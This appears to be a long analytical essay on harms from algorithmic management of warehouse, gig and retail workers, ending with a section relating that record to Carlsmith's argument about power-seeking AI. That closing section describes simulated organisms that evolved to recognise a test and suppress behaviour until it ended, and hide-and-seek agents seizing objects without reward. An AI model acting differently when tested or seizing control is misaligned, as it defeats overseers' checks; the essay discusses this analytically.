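In December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, partly over data from workers' scanners. The measures it objected to included one that logged pauses of ten minutes or more and another that logged pauses of one to ten minutes. The CNIL considered this excessive because workers might have to justify every short interruption. Amazon disputed the findings. The case was about privacy, so it doesn't show that the monitoring injured anyone.

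The CNIL's third objection was to a measure that flagged workers for scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon used the measure to protect the accuracy of its stock records, since rushing can lead to mistakes. It therefore already had software that could detect when someone was working too fast, at least over a couple of seconds. Project Elderwand needed a limit that held over a whole shift, which was harder.

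Several US states have passed laws on warehouse quotas. Washington's took effect in July 2024. It requires large distribution centers to disclose their quotas and to allow time for breaks, restroom visits and fetching safety equipment, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*. The first citations under the law went to a Safeway distribution center that tracked workers' movements and breaks, often down to the minute, to enforce quotas that changed frequently. The fines totaled just over $26,000, according to the department's *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025).

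California fined Amazon $5.9 million in June 2024 under a similar law, according to O'Donovan and Gurley's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2024) describes a bipartisan federal bill that would prohibit dangerous quotas and require employers to disclose any others.

These fines show that states are enforcing the laws but don't measure whether workers are safer. Injuries are falling nationally, so comparing a state before and after its law would probably show an improvement even if the law had done nothing. A better test would compare similar warehouses on either side of a state border.

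Disclosure should help most when workers don't know their quotas. A worker who knows the target can at least challenge it, and some Amazon workers told Senate staff that managers informed them days or weeks later that they had fallen behind. But a company can disclose a harmful quota and keep it. Washington's rule goes further by requiring quotas to allow for breaks, although it doesn't cap repetitions.

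### Overlooked or accepted

Items per hour is a proxy that omits strain on the body. Whether a higher rate causes more injuries is less certain. The evidence is strongest for picking at robotic sites, where the Elderwand estimates, the correlation with productivity and the pattern of minor injuries are all consistent with such an effect. None of this evidence comes from a controlled test of pace, and the state lost the one legal case that examined the question closely. A faster pace seems likely to cause a moderate increase in strains, but the evidence doesn't show how much of Amazon's high injury rate comes from pace.

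In 2020, Amazon's leaders had estimates of the harm to workers and turned down changes that might have slowed the work. They may have had doubts about the estimates that don't appear in the surviving documents. Still, this looks more like a company accepting a risk to its workers than a program exploiting a gap in its objective that nobody had noticed.

Amazon has also shown that its software can be designed to account for physical strain. The company says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. This change doesn't require workers to handle fewer items, whereas the proposals that met resistance might have lowered the rate.

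Amazon had little reason to fear fines. The federal regulator proposed less than $300,000 in penalties for more than 50 violations over two years, while its profit in 2023 was $36.9 billion. Injuries also cost a company money through compensation claims and lost work, but workers bear the pain and any lasting disability.

A supervisor with a stopwatch could enforce the same targets, and many factories timed workers this way long before computers. Software makes it easy to time every worker for the whole shift, and it can send a write-up without a manager first judging the worker too slow. This automation probably makes a bad target more harmful. But managers could have lowered the target or kept the write-ups paused without replacing the software.

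## Ride-hailing and delivery platforms: audits, court cases and regulators' findings

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms use software to offer each job to a particular worker and set the pay for it. The software sometimes suspends workers without a manager's involvement. Amazon's warehouse software, by contrast, times workers and flags the slowest but doesn't set their wages.

### How a platform matches and pays drivers

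Suppose two passengers request cars a few seconds apart, and two drivers are free. The table shows how long each driver would take to reach each passenger.

| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the platform sends the nearest free driver to each passenger in turn, A goes to passenger 1 and B to passenger 2, for a total of 11 minutes. If it waits a few seconds and considers both requests together, it can send A to passenger 2 and B to passenger 1, for a total of 7 minutes. Uber calls this batched matching. The task is a small version of the airline crew problem, except that nobody approves each assignment. Drivers without a match keep waiting, which costs the platform nothing if it doesn't pay for that time.

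When Uber launched in the UK, the fare depended on distance and duration, and Uber kept 20% of it, later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately. Both depend on the route, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on how drivers behave.

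Uber drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, but they don't see the passenger's fare, and Uber forbids them to ask. Around the end of 2024, Uber began to show drivers its average share for the week. Uber can see both prices for every trip and which offers each driver accepts.

### An audit built from drivers' own data

People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, used this right to obtain Uber's records on 258 UK drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these records, which cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

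Hourly pay depends heavily on whether waiting counts as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that it does, but Uber still pays only for driving to passengers and carrying them. The figures below are adjusted for inflation and leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
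| Only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The gap between the two rows comes from the time drivers spend waiting for jobs. The figures imply that waiting rose from about 40% of drivers' time to about 47%, which would explain roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

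Binns and colleagues adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which the UK's statistics office discourages because it tends to overstate inflation. Using a lower measure of inflation might remove most of the 3% fall but would leave most of the 14% fall.

### Uber's share of the fare

Uber's average cut per trip stayed at 25%, but its median cut rose to 29%. It kept more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more of the fare.

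Uber can keep more money even if its average percentage cut per trip stays the same. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. A fixed cut of 25% gives Uber £12.50. If it takes 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, its average cut per trip is still 25%, but it receives £17, or 34% of the total. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took larger percentage cuts on more expensive trips. They estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 (January 2020 to February 2022) to £11.70 (March 2023 to October 2024).

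Dynamic pricing probably explains only part of that increase. The earlier period includes 2020, when the commission in the data was still 20%. The researchers also don't appear to have adjusted the two amounts for inflation. UK prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods, which alone would raise £8.47 to just over £10.

Binns also told the BBC that drivers earn less per minute when customers pay more. The evidence is a chart that groups trips by the size of Uber's cut. The cut is large when the fare is high or the driver's pay is low, so the trips with the largest cuts would tend to have high fares and low pay even if the two were unrelated. Grouping the trips by fare would be a better test.

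Uber said it did not "recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. Uber also said its share had been stable for several years when averaged over a week. The two sides may disagree partly because Uber excludes passenger discounts and outside charges from its share and the researchers didn't. Uber could largely settle the question by publishing the fare and the driver's pay for each trip.

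### Inequality and predictability

The researchers compared individual pay for the 114 drivers with records for both the year before the change and the year after. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the average dropped about 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this drop larger than the 14% drop among all drivers, so it may not have adjusted these amounts for inflation.

The drivers who gained and those who lost had earned similar amounts before the change, and their pay diverged afterward. But the researchers had grouped them by whether their pay rose or fell, so some divergence was inevitable. Comparing the spread of pay across all 114 drivers in each year would better test whether inequality grew. Those who gained didn't clearly differ in hours or experience, but they tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered. This is consistent with drivers' suspicion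 that the system favors people who rarely refuse, but doesn't confirm it.

To measure how predictable pay was, the researchers trained a linear regression on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for less accurate ones.

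| Year used for training | Year predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made it much less useful for drivers to know what trips pay. The failure in 2023 supports this, but the good predictions from 2017 and 2019 don't. They also contradict the paper's statement that older data gave consistently poor results. A score of −54 may mean that the contents of Uber's records changed. The meaning of at least one field, the passenger's fare, did change in February 2022.

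Pay in 2024 was about as predictable from the previous year's data as it had been before dynamic pricing. That helps someone who can analyse 60 variables across more than 100,000 trips, but a driver has only their own trips, so pay may still seem unpredictable to them.

### Did dynamic pricing lower pay?

The 258 drivers are volunteers from a UK workforce of about 100,000, and Worker Info Exchange campaigns on their behalf. The researchers used only records that Uber supplied after October 2023, when dynamic pricing was already in place. Drivers whose pay had just fallen had more reason to sign up, so the finding that 93 of 114 drivers were worse off may overstate the proportion in the whole workforce. Drivers who quit over low pay may be missing, which would have the opposite effect. Volunteer bias is less of a problem for the findings on Uber's cut, since drivers couldn't see the cut and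 could hardly have signed up because of it.

The lack of a comparison group is more serious. Most of the fall in hourly pay came from waiting, which depends on how many drivers are working. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited heavily, and one mentioned 10,000 new drivers. If so, hourly pay would probably have fallen under the old formula too. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. However, the OECD incident entry *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025) attributes the lower earnings directly to the algorithm.

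London got dynamic pricing before some other cities, so researchers could compare London with those cities during the months in between. They would need data from more drivers outside London and the exact dates of the change, which Uber hasn't published.

If recruitment was the main cause, the problem is still an omitted harm of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. More drivers on the road mean faster pickups for passengers but longer waits for drivers. However, Uber's managers decide whether to recruit, and they could recruit more drivers under any pricing formula.

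### Deliveroo's ranking and the Foodinho fines

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book the coming week's shifts. Fava (2021), in *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo*, explains that booking opened to different riders at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00. Deliveroo ranked riders using two scores, one for reliability and one for working at peak times, and a rider's rank decided when they could start booking. Those who started at 17:00 chose from the remaining shifts.

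Deliveroo's reliability score fell when a rider missed a booked shift, whatever the reason. On December 31, 2020, a court in Bologna ruled this discriminatory because it treated riders who were ill or on strike like those who stayed away for trivial reasons (Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale*). The court ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm, publicize the decision and pay €50,000, according to IOE, an employers' organization. Deliveroo replied that it no longer used the booking system, which had been optional (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*).

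Deliveroo's system used missed shifts as a proxy for unreliability, which failed when riders were ill or on strike. The company could have fixed this simply by excusing those absences. According to Marà, the court considered the design a "conscious choice" by management. Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* describes the finding as one of *potential* discrimination. The finding concerned how the system worked, so it doesn't show how many riders lost shifts or how much pay they lost.

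Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. In 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million for not properly telling riders how its rating system worked, doing too little to ensure the ratings were accurate and fair, and giving riders no adequate way to have a person review a decision. In 2022 a Foodinho rider died in a road accident in Florence during a delivery, and the company sent the rider an automatic message saying it had deactivated the account. The authority opened a new investigation and in November 2024 fined Foodinho €5 million over its handling of data on more than 35,000 riders.

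These fines were for failures to inform and protect riders. They didn't establish that the ratings were wrong or that the software caused the accident. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that a Milan court put Deliveroo's and Glovo's Italian businesses under judicial supervision in 2026, in a case about labor exploitation.

### Dutch rulings on access and suspension

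Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so Dutch courts and regulators have handled many of the complaints against it. In one group of cases, drivers backed by Worker Info Exchange sued Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, for their data and explanations of automated decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers in April 2023. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in some dismissals for alleged fraud. It also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding all explanation of how the companies assigned work and set pay.

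In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated decisions it made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. The authority also found that the software deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. EU law generally forbids decisions with such serious effects unless a person is meaningfully involved. No human took part in these decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

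Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, arguing that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number understates how many people the practice affected because it excludes fraud suspensions and other years. The fine is also a poor measure of the harm, since the authority based it on Uber's turnover in 2025.

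In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Surveys like this may attract people with grievances, and the result comes from a different legal system. Even a much lower error rate would matter to workers who lose their income while they wait for a review.

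### Delivery deadlines and road accidents

Delivery platforms give riders a deadline for each order, and some have cut riders' pay for being late. The best-known evidence that this is dangerous comes from a September 2020 investigation of the Chinese platforms Meituan and Ele.me by the magazine *Renwu*. It reported that the time limit for a three-kilometer delivery had dropped from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. It also cited Shanghai police figures showing that one delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017.

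Riders described a feedback loop. Suppose the software sets each deadline so that 95% of recent deliveries would have met it. Some riders speed, run red lights or ride against traffic to avoid a penalty, so deliveries get faster. The software then uses these faster times to set a shorter deadline, and riders have to take the same risks to keep up. Amazon's targets can rise in a similar way when they follow a team's output, but the riders' delivery times also reflect illegal shortcuts.

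The loop is plausible, but the accident figures don't show how much it contributed. The number of riders and orders was growing quickly, so accidents would have risen even if riding had not become more dangerous. Surveys in China and the UK have linked time pressure to risky riding and crashes, but they rely on riders' own reports, and people who take more risks may feel more rushed or work at busier times. A stronger study would compare the same riders' accidents before and after a platform relaxed its deadlines, with riders on another platform as controls.

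Companies can set tight delivery deadlines without an algorithm. Domino's Pizza promised delivery within 30 minutes in the United States for years, but dropped the guarantee in 1993 after a jury awarded nearly $79 million to a woman injured in a collision with one of its drivers. Unlike a fixed promise, the software on newer platforms can set a separate deadline for every order and keep tightening it.

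In July 2021, seven Chinese government bodies told food platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, and to set moderate targets and relax delivery deadlines. Meituan then disclosed that it calculates several estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest. Rules that took effect in 2022 require platforms that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Meituan later said it would stop deducting pay for late deliveries by the end of 2025. These changes directly address the likely cause of accidents, but it's hard to tell how many they have prevented, because the numbers of riders and orders have also kept changing.

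### Would disclosure have helped?

Nearly all of these cases involve opaque rules, but the role of that opacity differs from case to case. One way to judge its role is to ask what would have happened if the company had published its rules and changed nothing else.

Platforms sometimes harm drivers by not disclosing how they treat refusals. One driver said that after two refusals they accepted poor jobs because they feared the system had started to ignore them. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they took unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Telling drivers that refusals carry no penalty would remove the danger if that were true. Where a platform does penalize refusals, the harm comes from the penalty itself, and disclosing it would give drivers even more reason to accept.

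Knowing how a scheduling system penalises workers may not be enough to protect them. Deliveroo's riders watched the system, compared notes with union delegates and worked out that they lost access to shifts when they were absent, according to *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* by Fassina, a lawyer for the union federation that brought the case. Riders who understood the penalty still faced it, and those who were ill could do little to avoid it. Secrecy had mainly helped to conceal the discrimination, and uncovering the rule made the lawsuit possible.

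Uber takes a variable cut of fares. Showing a driver that Uber kept 45% of a fare wouldn't raise the pay for that trip, but it would let drivers compare platforms, refuse bad offers or bargain collectively. These options are worth less when many other drivers are waiting for the same job.

Suspended drivers have more difficulty getting the decision reversed when they aren't told the reasons for it. A driver accused of fraud needs to know which trips looked suspicious in order to show, for example, that a detour avoided a closed road. The driver also needs to reach a person with the authority to change the decision. Publishing the general formula for detecting fraud would help the driver much less than explaining the particular decision, and might help actual cheats.

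### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect people who work through apps. The European Commission estimates that there are about 43 million of them. The directive presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms also cover people who really are self-employed.

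Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and the main factors those systems use. They may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

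These rules would most help people like the suspended Uber drivers. They might also help with delivery deadlines, because the directive forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. They would do less about Uber's cut, because platforms must disclose the main factors behind a driver's pay but the directive doesn't limit the company's share. Drivers who gain employee status could benefit more from the minimum wage, especially if it covers waiting time. None of this applies to the drivers in the Oxford audit, because the UK has left the EU.

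A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and governments had until December 2, 2026 to pass them. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported the next day that only four of the 27 member states had done so. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, named them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, including Sweden and Bulgaria, already complied with parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

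The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive. Until the remaining countries act, most platform workers in the EU must rely on existing national law and on the data protection rules that the Dutch authority used against Uber. Uber's fine came six years after the first drivers complained in 2020.

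## Shift scheduling in shops: a randomized experiment and worker surveys

Shop workers in the United States usually know their hourly wage, unlike Uber's drivers, but many learn only a few days ahead how many hours they will work and when, partly because software fits staffing to expected sales. The evidence about the software's effects includes a randomized experiment, which the earlier cases lacked. The clothing retailer Gap let researchers make schedules steadier in some stores and compare the results with those in other stores.

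### From a sales forecast to a shift

Labor makes up an estimated 85% of the costs a store can control. A retailer typically forecasts a store's sales or customer numbers by adjusting the figures from the same week of the previous year for business trends and the weather. A formula converts the forecast into a budget of labor hours. A scheduling program then assigns hours to full-time employees first and divides the rest among part-timers according to when they are available. Williams, Lambert and colleagues describe this process in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, a 2018 report from the Center for WorkLife Law.

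Part-timers' hours can vary much more than sales do. Suppose a store expects to sell $52,000 of clothes one week and $45,000 the next, and budgets an hour of labor for every $125 of sales. The budget falls 13%, from 416 hours to 360. If managers and full-time staff keep 200 hours in both weeks, part-timers' hours fall 26%, from 216 to 160.

A retailer that publishes its schedule later can use a more recent forecast, so short notice helps it match staff to customers. With on-call shifts, which give even less notice, workers keep the time free and find out a few hours beforehand whether the store needs them. If it doesn't, they often aren't paid.

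### The Gap experiment

Gap first tried several scheduling changes in three San Francisco stores. In October 2015 it adopted two of them nationwide, requiring managers to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. Both rules applied to every store in the later experiment, so the results don't show the effect of either rule.

The experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. In 19 of them, managers agreed to try five more practices. They would start and end shifts at standard times, give each person a core schedule with the same days and hours every week, and aim to give a small group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through a phone app without asking a manager. Gap also paid for extra sales staff at 13 of these stores, at times when the researchers expected this to increase sales. The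 other nine stores were the comparison group.

*Doing Well by Doing Good*, a 2022 paper by Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues, reported the final results. Sales rose by 3.3% and labor fell by 1.8%, so productivity, or sales per hour of labor, rose by 5.1%. The 2018 report had given a 7% rise in median sales, but the 2022 figure is safer to use because it comes from a fuller, peer-reviewed analysis.

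The 2022 estimates compare all the stores assigned to the program with all the others, whether or not managers did what they had agreed to. Managers had promised to adopt the practices only as far as business conditions allowed, and two stores never chose anyone for the 20-hour group. Partial adoption lowers the average effect. For example, if a practice raises productivity by 15% but only a third of stores adopt it, the average gain is 5%. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* gives a gain of 16.4% from models that accounted for compliance. This figure is less reliable because it depends on how well the researchers measured compliance.

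Schedules became only slightly steadier. A part-timer with 16 shifts a month could expect nearly ten of them at the same time of day, compared with about nine without the program. The share of shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule was 41% with the program and 46% without it.

The suggested reasons why such small changes increased sales are plausible. Someone who worked every Tuesday knew which promotional signs to put up on Tuesdays. Fewer people arrived late, so employees spent less time covering for coworkers. Experienced employees were less likely to quit, although overall turnover didn't change. The stores sold more to the customers who came in rather than attracting more customers, so they probably weren't just taking business from other Gap stores nearby.

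Managers introduced the five practices together, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The extra staff might have increased sales even without steadier schedules, but they cost only about $31,200, while the 2018 report estimated the added revenue at $2.9 million. Even half that amount, roughly what the later sales figure implies, would be hard to attribute mainly to the extra staff.

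The experiment was also small, with 19 treated stores and nine comparison stores. Three of the treated stores came from the earlier trial and were not randomly assigned. All the stores belonged to one clothing chain, and their managers had volunteered.

The benefits to workers were mixed. About half of the part-timers wanted more hours, but the average associate didn't get them. However, the 77 people chosen for the 20-hour group went from 21 hours a week to 26.

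Even so, the results weaken the usual defense of unstable schedules, that shops can't afford steadier ones. A high work rate in a warehouse may injure workers and still increase the company's profits, but Gap's less stable schedules seem to have hurt both the workers and the company. Gap's labor planning left out a cost, as the objectives in the theory of omitted costs do, but the company bore much of that cost itself.

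Gap could easily miss this cost because its accounts show payroll every week but not the sales lost when nobody was free to find the right size. Lost sales can even make low staffing look right, because the next year's labor budget starts from this year's sales.

### Customers, head office and software

Williams and colleagues found that changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed head office for much of the rest. One expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another reported four changes to promotions in a single week, and even a simple change could mean replacing all the signs in the store. Visits from executives were also disruptive. One manager had to add 100 to 150 hours of work on four days' notice, and another used 70 hours to prepare for a visit that never happened.

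UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Stable scheduling in retail is good for business and workers* concludes that corporate decisions caused most of the fluctuation in demand for labor. This goes further than the evidence, because the researchers didn't measure head office's share. The 70% unrelated to customer numbers also includes other causes, such as sick days and employees' other commitments. Store managers may also have been more willing to blame head office than their own planning.

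The 30% figure describes a store's total hours, but one person's hours can change a lot even when the total stays the same. Suppose three part-timers share 45 hours a week. Each could work 15 hours every week, or one could work 22, another 15 and the third 8, with the first and third trading places the next week. If both plans cover the same shifts at the same cost, a solver that optimizes only coverage and cost will score them equally and choose the steadier one only by chance.

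Similarly, in one of the Gap stores, average weekly hours across part-timers stayed fairly level over six months while individuals' hours varied widely.

Gap's scheduling program filled the budgeted hours with people who had said they were available. It didn't account for their skills, and managers who wanted to reuse an earlier schedule had to override the one it generated. At first, head office discouraged managers from making changes. Some people there dismissed their complaints as "emotional scheduling", a term promoted by software vendors, according to the Center for WorkLife Law.

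The program generated schedules the same way throughout the experiment, and managers who adopted the new practices usually overrode some or all of its output. Overriding it could also save time. One manager's weekly scheduling work fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half. On-call shifts were easier to end. Gap changed the program so that managers couldn't schedule them, and the practice stopped immediately.

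Late deliveries, new promotions and tight payroll budgets were much bigger obstacles to these changes than the software, which did nothing to prevent them. When the study ended, Gap cut the required notice from two weeks to ten days, reversing part of the reform.

Both groups of stores used the same program, so the experiment can't show whether optimization makes schedules unstable. Shifts might have been just as erratic if a manager had scheduled them by hand with the same payroll budget, and a program with a penalty for changing people's hours might have produced steadier schedules than the managers did. A retailer could test the penalty by adding it to the program in randomly chosen stores.

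### Sleep and distress

*Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2019) reports a survey of 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large retail and food companies. Schneider and Harknett recruited the workers through Facebook advertisements and weighted the answers to match the national workforce. About two-thirds of the workers got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. In the month before the survey, half worked a "clopening" (closing the store at night and opening it the next morning), and 14% had a shift canceled.

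Canceled shifts went along with worse wellbeing, even after adjustments for wages, household income, weekly hours and other characteristics.

| | Shift canceled in the past month | No canceled shift |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 64% | 43% |
| Fair or poor sleep | 82% | 72% |
| Unhappiness | 43% | 26% |

These differences don't establish that canceled shifts cause distress, because stores that cancel shifts may also have harsher managers, and workers who are already distressed may be more likely to remember a cancellation. Schneider and Harknett also estimate that ending on-call shifts would reduce distress among affected workers by 15 percentage points. That estimate is right only if on-call shifts caused the whole difference in distress between workers who had them and similar workers who didn't.

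*Losing sleep over work scheduling* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020), a survey of more than 16,000 workers, linked unstable schedules to trouble falling asleep, waking during the night and waking up tired. The Gap experiment is better evidence that schedules affect sleep, because the researchers changed the schedules. It improved associates' sleep quality by 6–8%, according to the Center for WorkLife Law. However, only about half of the associates answered the experiment's surveys, and those in the treated stores knew about the program.

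### What scheduling laws have changed

At least ten US cities and states have passed "fair workweek" laws, which typically require large chains to give two weeks' notice of schedules. All of them require extra pay for some late changes, according to The Shift Project (2026), the research group behind Schneider and Harknett's surveys.

Seattle's law took effect in 2017. For *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) surveyed 754 covered workers before the law, 747 in its first year and 441 in its second. They compared changes in Seattle with changes at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. In those areas, they surveyed 5,394 workers before the law and 2,619 in its second year.

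Relative to the other areas, the share of Seattle workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 11 percentage points, as did the share who slept well. The share who were happy rose by 7 points. Material hardship, such as difficulty paying bills or affording food, fell by 10 points. But the law had no significant effect on distress, the outcome with the largest gap in the 2019 survey, so some of that gap may have had other causes.

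The effect on sleep looks too large. Workers had reported an average of 2.8 of six kinds of unpredictability, such as short notice and on-call shifts, and the law reduced that average by only 0.5. From these results, the study predicts that removing all six would raise the share of good sleepers from 31% to 80%, which is hard to believe. Something else may have improved in Seattle at the same time.

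The effects were also smaller when the researchers compared Seattle workers with workers just outside the city. They suggest that the law may have improved schedules outside the city too, but a region-wide improvement unrelated to the law would produce the same pattern.

*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) applies the same approach to laws in Seattle, New York City, Chicago, Philadelphia and Oregon. Its data cover 87,123 workers at 217 companies between 2017 and 2023.

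| | Share of covered workers before the law | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 |
| Clopening in the past month | 45% | −8 |
| Change to a shift's timing | 65% | −7 |
| Canceled shift | 15% | −3 (not significant) |
| On-call shift | 24% | −1 (not significant) |

The first two effects held up under every alternative method the researchers tried, while the effect on timing changes was less robust. The researchers report no effect on canceled shifts, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a fall of almost 7 percentage points, nearly half the original share.

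Schneider and colleagues found no sign that employers cut wages or benefits to pay for the changes, and no significant effect on weekly hours. Records from a scheduling software vendor, covering three employers, also show that workers got more notice and didn't lose hours. One earlier study found that the laws pushed more people into part-time work they didn't want, but its researchers couldn't reliably tell from their data which workers the laws covered.

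The effect on notice ranged from about 5 points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York, where the study covered only fast-food workers. New York has also won the largest settlements from employers. This suggests that enforcement matters, although the researchers had no direct measure of it. Most cities investigate only after a worker complains.

A 2024 survey of 1,781 workers, reported in *U.S. workers and managers experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025), found less favorable results for New York. Only 31% of the city's covered fast-food workers said they got two weeks' notice, compared with 57% of covered workers in Seattle. Workers covered by New York's law were also barely more likely than uncovered workers to get that much notice. Both studies could be right if fast-food workers in New York used to get much less notice than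 other workers. The 2024 survey can't confirm this because it has no data from before the law.

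## Does this record count against agentic planning as the test of existential danger?

Quota laws, scheduling laws and fines against Uber took years to arrive, but the software involved did nothing to delay them. This makes the record a useful check on one part of Carlsmith's argument, that harm from systems that don't seek power should stay within limits. It is much weaker evidence about whether more capable systems would seek power.

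A crew solver may count as a planner, but it lacks the strategic awareness that Carlsmith's test also requires. A harmful crew solver is therefore a counterexample only if the test was meant to cover every kind of harm.

### Three claims about planners

Someone who cites scheduling failures against this test could be denying that only agentic planners cause harm, that only agentic planners seek power, or that only power-seeking is likely to end in existential catastrophe.

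The record shows that systems can cause harm without agentic planning. Amazon's tracking software and Deliveroo's reliability score counted and ranked people without searching for a plan, so they are better evidence than the airline and school bus optimizers, which may be planners themselves. Carlsmith never claimed otherwise. His 2021 report accepts that systems that don't seek power "may cause a lot of harm", and describes its subject as one specific worry about AI among many.

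The record can't test the claim that only agentic planners seek power, because none of the systems in it sought power. Two experiments that Carlsmith describes are more relevant. In one, OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, although they earned no reward for touching them. It isn't clear how much planning this involved.

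In the other experiment, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating faster over time. His program moved each new mutant to a test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating until it was over. Ofria then randomized the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to behave unpredictably, so some still got through. Nothing suggests that they planned this, and selection was enough to produce behavior that defeated a human control. Carlsmith allows for exceptions of this general kind and mentions power-seeking by systems outside the definition as one reason the 5% estimate is a lower bound.

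Carlsmith calls power-seeking "the most salient route" to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behavior, which leaves room for other routes and for deliberate misuse. No scheduling failure came close to threatening humanity's future. That fits his claim, but it would probably also be true if the claim were false. The record is more useful for checking the reasoning behind the claim.

### Why harm without power-seeking should stay limited

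Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with ordinary accidents, such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, in which the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up. A capable system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it.

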